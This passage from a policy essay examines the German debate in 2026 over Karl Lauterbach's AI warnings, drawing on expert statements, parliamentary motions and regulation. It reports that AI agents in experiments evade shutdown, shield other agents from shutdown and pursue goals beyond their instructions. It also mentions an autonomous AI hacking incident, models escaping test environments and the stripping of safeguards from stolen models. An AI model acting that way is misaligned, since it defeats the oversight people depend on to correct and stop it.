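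Sander (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly in the taz article *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ("Yes, AI will kill us all. But not the way you think"). Sander calls the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous and treats it as a diversion by Anthropic from a much more immediate threat. Rudl gives examples of what such critics would rather discuss. He writes that the companies have taken personal data and copyrighted work without asking, and that people suddenly find themselves living next to data centres. He cites an internal memo in which a Microsoft manager called this possibly the greatest theft of labour in human history.

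This argument can apply even to a politician who sells no AI, because it doesn't depend on a motive. Lauterbach helps decide what a parliamentary committee discusses, and the committee can't spend the same afternoon on both biological weapons and biased software. But his critics would have to name something the committee dropped or neglected as a result, and none of these authors has looked at its agenda.

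It is also unclear whether Lauterbach's September warning counts as a doomsday scenario or a real danger. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Diese konkreten Gefahren drohen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) asks whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers, and the editors filed the article under the keyword "terrorist attack". If terrorism is one of the real dangers, Lauterbach was raising the kind of issue these critics want politicians to discuss.

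## Support for the warnings among researchers and politicians

Several German researchers and politicians share some of Lauterbach's worries about AI, but hardly anyone seems to defend him by name. A few searches found no party colleague, minister or AI safety researcher who defended his September interview, though such a limited search could easily have missed a friendly remark in a speech or on X.

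The evidence that anyone supported Lauterbach by name is weak. In July he wrote that he and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, agreed on the need for a German AI platform, but this is Lauterbach's account of Wildberger's view, and it has nothing to do with terrorists. According to a teaser in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, a researcher agreed with "a Cologne politician" about human extinction, but that politician may not have been Lauterbach. Most other support for such warnings came in response to Amodei's call or to events in the United States.

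### Nine researchers on Amodei's proposals

The Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment on science news, asked nine researchers what they thought of Amodei's call and published their statements on 14 September as *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Does AI research need to slow down?") (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were assessing Amodei's proposals, not replying to Lauterbach.

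Amodei wanted outside teams to have largely unrestricted access to the places where the leading American companies develop, test and monitor their models. He also wanted democracies to agree on common rules, voluntary at first and later binding. He suggested certificates, so that a model able to break out of its test environment would need proof that it was very unlikely to do so. He wanted governments to coordinate the pace of development worldwide, with the option of a halt, and to agree to ban uses such as developing weapons, which is the proposal closest to Lauterbach's warning.

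According to the center's summary, the researchers found sensible ideas in these proposals but wanted them worked out in detail, checked and connected to existing regulators. They considered the risks of AI real but hardly quantifiable. The editors wrote this summary, so it isn't a joint declaration, and nine people chosen by a press office don't represent German research as a whole. The group is varied, though, and includes the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson and the legal scholars Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann. Two of the computer scientists, Kristian Kersting of Darmstadt and Jonas Geiping of Tübingen, had spoken three weeks earlier at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing on the future of language models, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026).

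Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, thinks Amodei's direction is right but doubts that the plan will work. Amodei makes the plan conditional on the United States extending its lead over China, and Hagendorff objects that a national arms race and a coordinated slowdown are hard to combine. There is a case for the condition, since a three-month pause could erase a company's or country's two-month lead but not a two-year one. But measures that protect the lead, such as export controls on AI chips, also give China a reason to hurry and little reason to sign an agreement.

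Hagendorff also doubts that Germany has enough staff to test AI models for safety. Safety tests take time and can't keep up with the technology. He says Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and trains almost nobody who could examine a model independently. His own title shows how new the field is there. A year earlier, the program for Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) listed him as head of a group on the ethics of generative AI.

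He does believe that people could lose control of AI, though gradually rather than in a single event. In his view, people hand decisions to systems whose output nobody checks in detail any more, and eventually they lack the time and technical means to take those decisions back. He says that AI agents in experiments already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from being shut down and pursue goals beyond their instructions. He regards the recent autonomous hacking attack by AI involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a typical example of this. Amodei had cited the same incident as a reason for his call.

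This supports part of what the September commentators dismissed, but not Lauterbach's claim about terrorists, because Hagendorff describes systems that do harm without anyone asking them to.

### Risks without numbers

Asked about the claim that AI has a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity, Hagendorff called such figures *Scheinpräzision* (false precision). He said that no method produces the ten per cent figure and no data support it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because houses burn down every year, but there are no past human extinctions on which to base an estimate.

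Hagendorff's objection is a good argument against the number, but it does not show that the danger is smaller, because an estimate made without data can be too low as easily as too high. He also relies on judgement himself when he calls a sudden takeover by AI unlikely and a chain of small incidents likely, although these words are vaguer than a percentage and so claim less.

Researchers can measure people's abilities more easily than the probability of an attack. They could give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, set both groups harmless laboratory tasks, and count how many people in each succeed. This would measure how much the model helps beginners, but a forecast of attacks would also require knowing how many beginners want to poison anybody.

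In 2024 and 2025, well before the excitement of September 2026, the federal research ministry funded a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes a plan to review the literature, interview experts and run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. According to the project description, there are no consistent approaches to assessing systemic or existential risks from AI.

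The ministry funded this project to find out whether the fear of extinction is justified, and the researchers seem to have approached that fear with some suspicion. The team, which includes Bareis, who wrote the study on how chatbots came to be hyped, titled one of its conference talks "Hyping Up AI Beyond Human Controllability?" Its 2026 literature review is about the unspoken assumptions behind claims of existential risk. A politician could still cite the project as proof that the government takes extinction seriously.

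### An argument on television

On 20 October, *Markus Lanz*, a late-evening talk show on the public broadcaster ZDF, covered the risks of AI. Hans Uszkoreit, a researcher who has worked on language technology for decades, argued about them with an ethicist and a digital expert, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?").

The tabloid Express chose a different moment for its headline, *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht*. It refers to a female expert, presumably the ethicist, whom Lanz had to interrupt while she was speaking of "relatively catastrophic doomsday scenarios". But Lanz himself warned urgently of the consequences when Uszkoreit described how fast the technology was developing. Neither headline mentions Lauterbach, and both papers filed the discussion under celebrity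 news.

Such guests can disagree all evening about the question in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's headline without getting any closer to the risks. Looking at the same system, one person can deny that it is superintelligent because it still fails at things a child can do, and another can say that it is because it beats specialists in their own fields. Many of the dangers don't depend on the answer. The gradual loss of control that Hagendorff describes, for instance, only requires people to delegate too much.

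Lanz's reaction also blurs the usual division between calm experts and frightened laypeople. A researcher can be enthusiastic about the same rapid progress that frightens a listener. The two may agree about what the machines can do but disagree about whether society can keep up.

### The claim about dangerous substances

Of Lauterbach's warnings, the one about terrorists is closest to the subject of a study on biotechnology and AI by TAB, parliament's technology assessment office. TAB took up the subject at the initiative of the defence committee, according to the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026). That document announced a public session on 8 July at which TAB was to discuss its results with members of parliament and outside experts. Lauterbach's committee submitted the study, but it did not start as his project, which makes it a better check on his warning. TAB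 recommended monitoring and did not make a forecast.

An attack with a poison or a pathogen takes knowledge and physical work, and AI mainly makes the knowledge easier to get. A model can search and explain the scientific literature, propose molecules and help a beginner understand why an experiment failed. It doesn't supply restricted materials, a laboratory or practical skill, and an amateur could still be poisoned or infected, or attract the attention of the police.

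The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo illustrates that these obstacles matter but do not always prevent deadly attacks. Although the sect had money and trained scientists, its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed, but in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo underground with the nerve agent sarin.

Calm and alarmed experts can both have a point, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. If an attack requires five steps and an amateur has a one in five chance of managing each, the chance of managing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If AI raises the chance to four in five for the two steps that depend mostly on knowledge, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 200. The risk from each amateur has grown sixteenfold, but almost all of them still fail. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which real steps are not. The risk to the public also depends on how many people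 try, and AI help might encourage more of them.

AI could help a trained chemist, who already has most of the knowledge, by proposing new substances, as Lauterbach's headline suggests. Fabio Urbina and colleagues tested part of this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They took a program that designs medicines and normally avoids poisonous molecules, and set it to search for poisonous ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

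If "develop" means proposing a dangerous molecule, AI could already do this at least four years before Lauterbach said it would happen "very soon". If it means delivering a substance that works, the physical steps remain an obstacle, and predictions about them require evidence about laboratories as well as software. Lauterbach's warning is therefore better founded than the charge of alarmism suggests, but the part that would frighten most readers has the least support.

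### Parties in the Bundestag

On 25 September the Bundestag discussed AI in an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a topical debate with short speeches and no vote. The Rhein-Zeitung's version of *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* notes that speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked the Greens, who are in opposition, for requesting it. The debate was about whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and whether the state is keeping its promise to protect people.

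The parties' written motions and questions are a better guide to their positions than thanks given in a debate without a vote, which commit speakers to little. Several of them combine Lauterbach's wish for protection from AI with his wish for more AI made in Germany.

The Greens support the warnings most clearly. In October 2025, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2025) submitted *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, a motion for "trustworthy AI" that asked the government to implement the EU's AI Act faster, promote innovation and strengthen digital sovereignty. A year later, the group emphasised safety in a new motion, which called for stronger state oversight and binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). Parliament scheduled a half-hour first debate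 on the new motion for 13 November, according to Hausding's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

The far-right AfD has taken a clearer position on developing AI than on controlling it. Its motion for a "national push" to the top of the digital world was the basis for an hour's debate on 12 June, according to Hausding (2026) in *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models the same day. In October the AfD also submitted a written question to the government about Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to quickly find weaknesses in existing software. The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) summarises it as a question about the risks and limits of large language models. The question doesn't necessarily endorse a warning, but it suggests that concern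 about powerful models isn't confined to the left.

The governing parties, the CDU/CSU and Lauterbach's own SPD, share responsibility for the government's position. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that the government said at the end of October that it saw a need for more research on the safety of powerful AI, was expanding its ability to analyse advanced models independently and supported common safety standards. This would address part of Hagendorff's complaint if the government can find the people to do the work. The government also has targets for start-ups and frontier laboratories, which Lauterbach thinks it is pursuing with too little ambition.

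Members of the coalition and the opposition have also been willing to discuss more speculative questions about AI. The AI & Data Summit's *Panel* (2026) was on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The programme scheduled Ralph Brinkhaus of the CDU/CSU and Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens to appear on it together three days before the Bundestag debate. Their agreement to take part does not show what either of them thinks of Lauterbach.

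His own committee's expert session in October was on the safety of AI agents, a topic closer to Hagendorff's concerns than to the September interview. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a company's systems can act on its own mistakes. Agents can also make misuse easier by carrying out a long series of steps for someone who couldn't manage them alone. The session could therefore be relevant to both accidents and terrorism, but safeguards against one may do little against the other. For example, a switch that lets users shut down a disobedient agent won't stop a user who wants the agent to do harm.

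### Control and catching up

Whether Germany can have both tighter control and a stronger AI industry depends largely on the kind of control. Companies may welcome clear responsibilities and competent authorities. When the Bundestag was about to pass the law implementing the AI Act in June, the digital industry association Bitkom called it good news for all companies that develop or use AI because it gave them more legal certainty. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of the association's management particularly welcomed the fact that companies now knew which authority was responsible for what.

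An expert at a Science Media Center Germany briefing made a similar point about funding. Some politicians believe poorly funded authorities will disturb business less, the expert said, but such authorities can't advise companies either. A start-up without a legal department needs that advice more than a large American company. This is a reasonable answer to Jarzombek's complaint about overregulation, but only if the rules are clear enough for officials to explain.

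Controlling AI and developing it also require the same experts. Someone who has trained a large model is better able to test one, so a German AI industry would, over time, give the state more examiners to choose from. In the short run, it would compete with the state for the few qualified people available and probably pay them more. Professorships in AI safety would help with both control and development, and would cost far less than a frontier laboratory.

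The Bundestag motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Make Europe a centre of AI") describes the American export controls of June as a wake-up call for Europe. A country that depends on buying AI from abroad can set conditions for its sale at home, but has little say over how foreign companies train it. Owning laboratories would give Germany more bargaining power in international talks, but also more to lose from an agreement to slow down AI development.

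The conflict is sharpest over rules that delay development. Rules about which models companies may sell in Europe affect American and European companies alike, while rules about training affect only laboratories under the jurisdiction of the government that makes them. Suppose a European laboratory is a year behind and builds two generations of models a year, and Europe alone requires it to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next. If work stops during the wait, the laboratory will be about 18 months behind after two generations. If everyone waits, the gap need not grow. A politician who wants both a slower pace and a German recovery therefore needs the rest of the world to cooperate, the part of Amodei's plan that Hagendorff doubts.

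Lauterbach's September warning about misuse also creates a difficulty for the German AI he wants. Every new laboratory with a frontier model has to keep criminals from stealing it, because they could run a copy without the maker's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. If the laboratory publishes the model for anyone to download, as many supporters of digital sovereignty would like, criminals don't need to steal it. Such a model is attractive to both German hospitals and terrorists because Washington can't switch it off.
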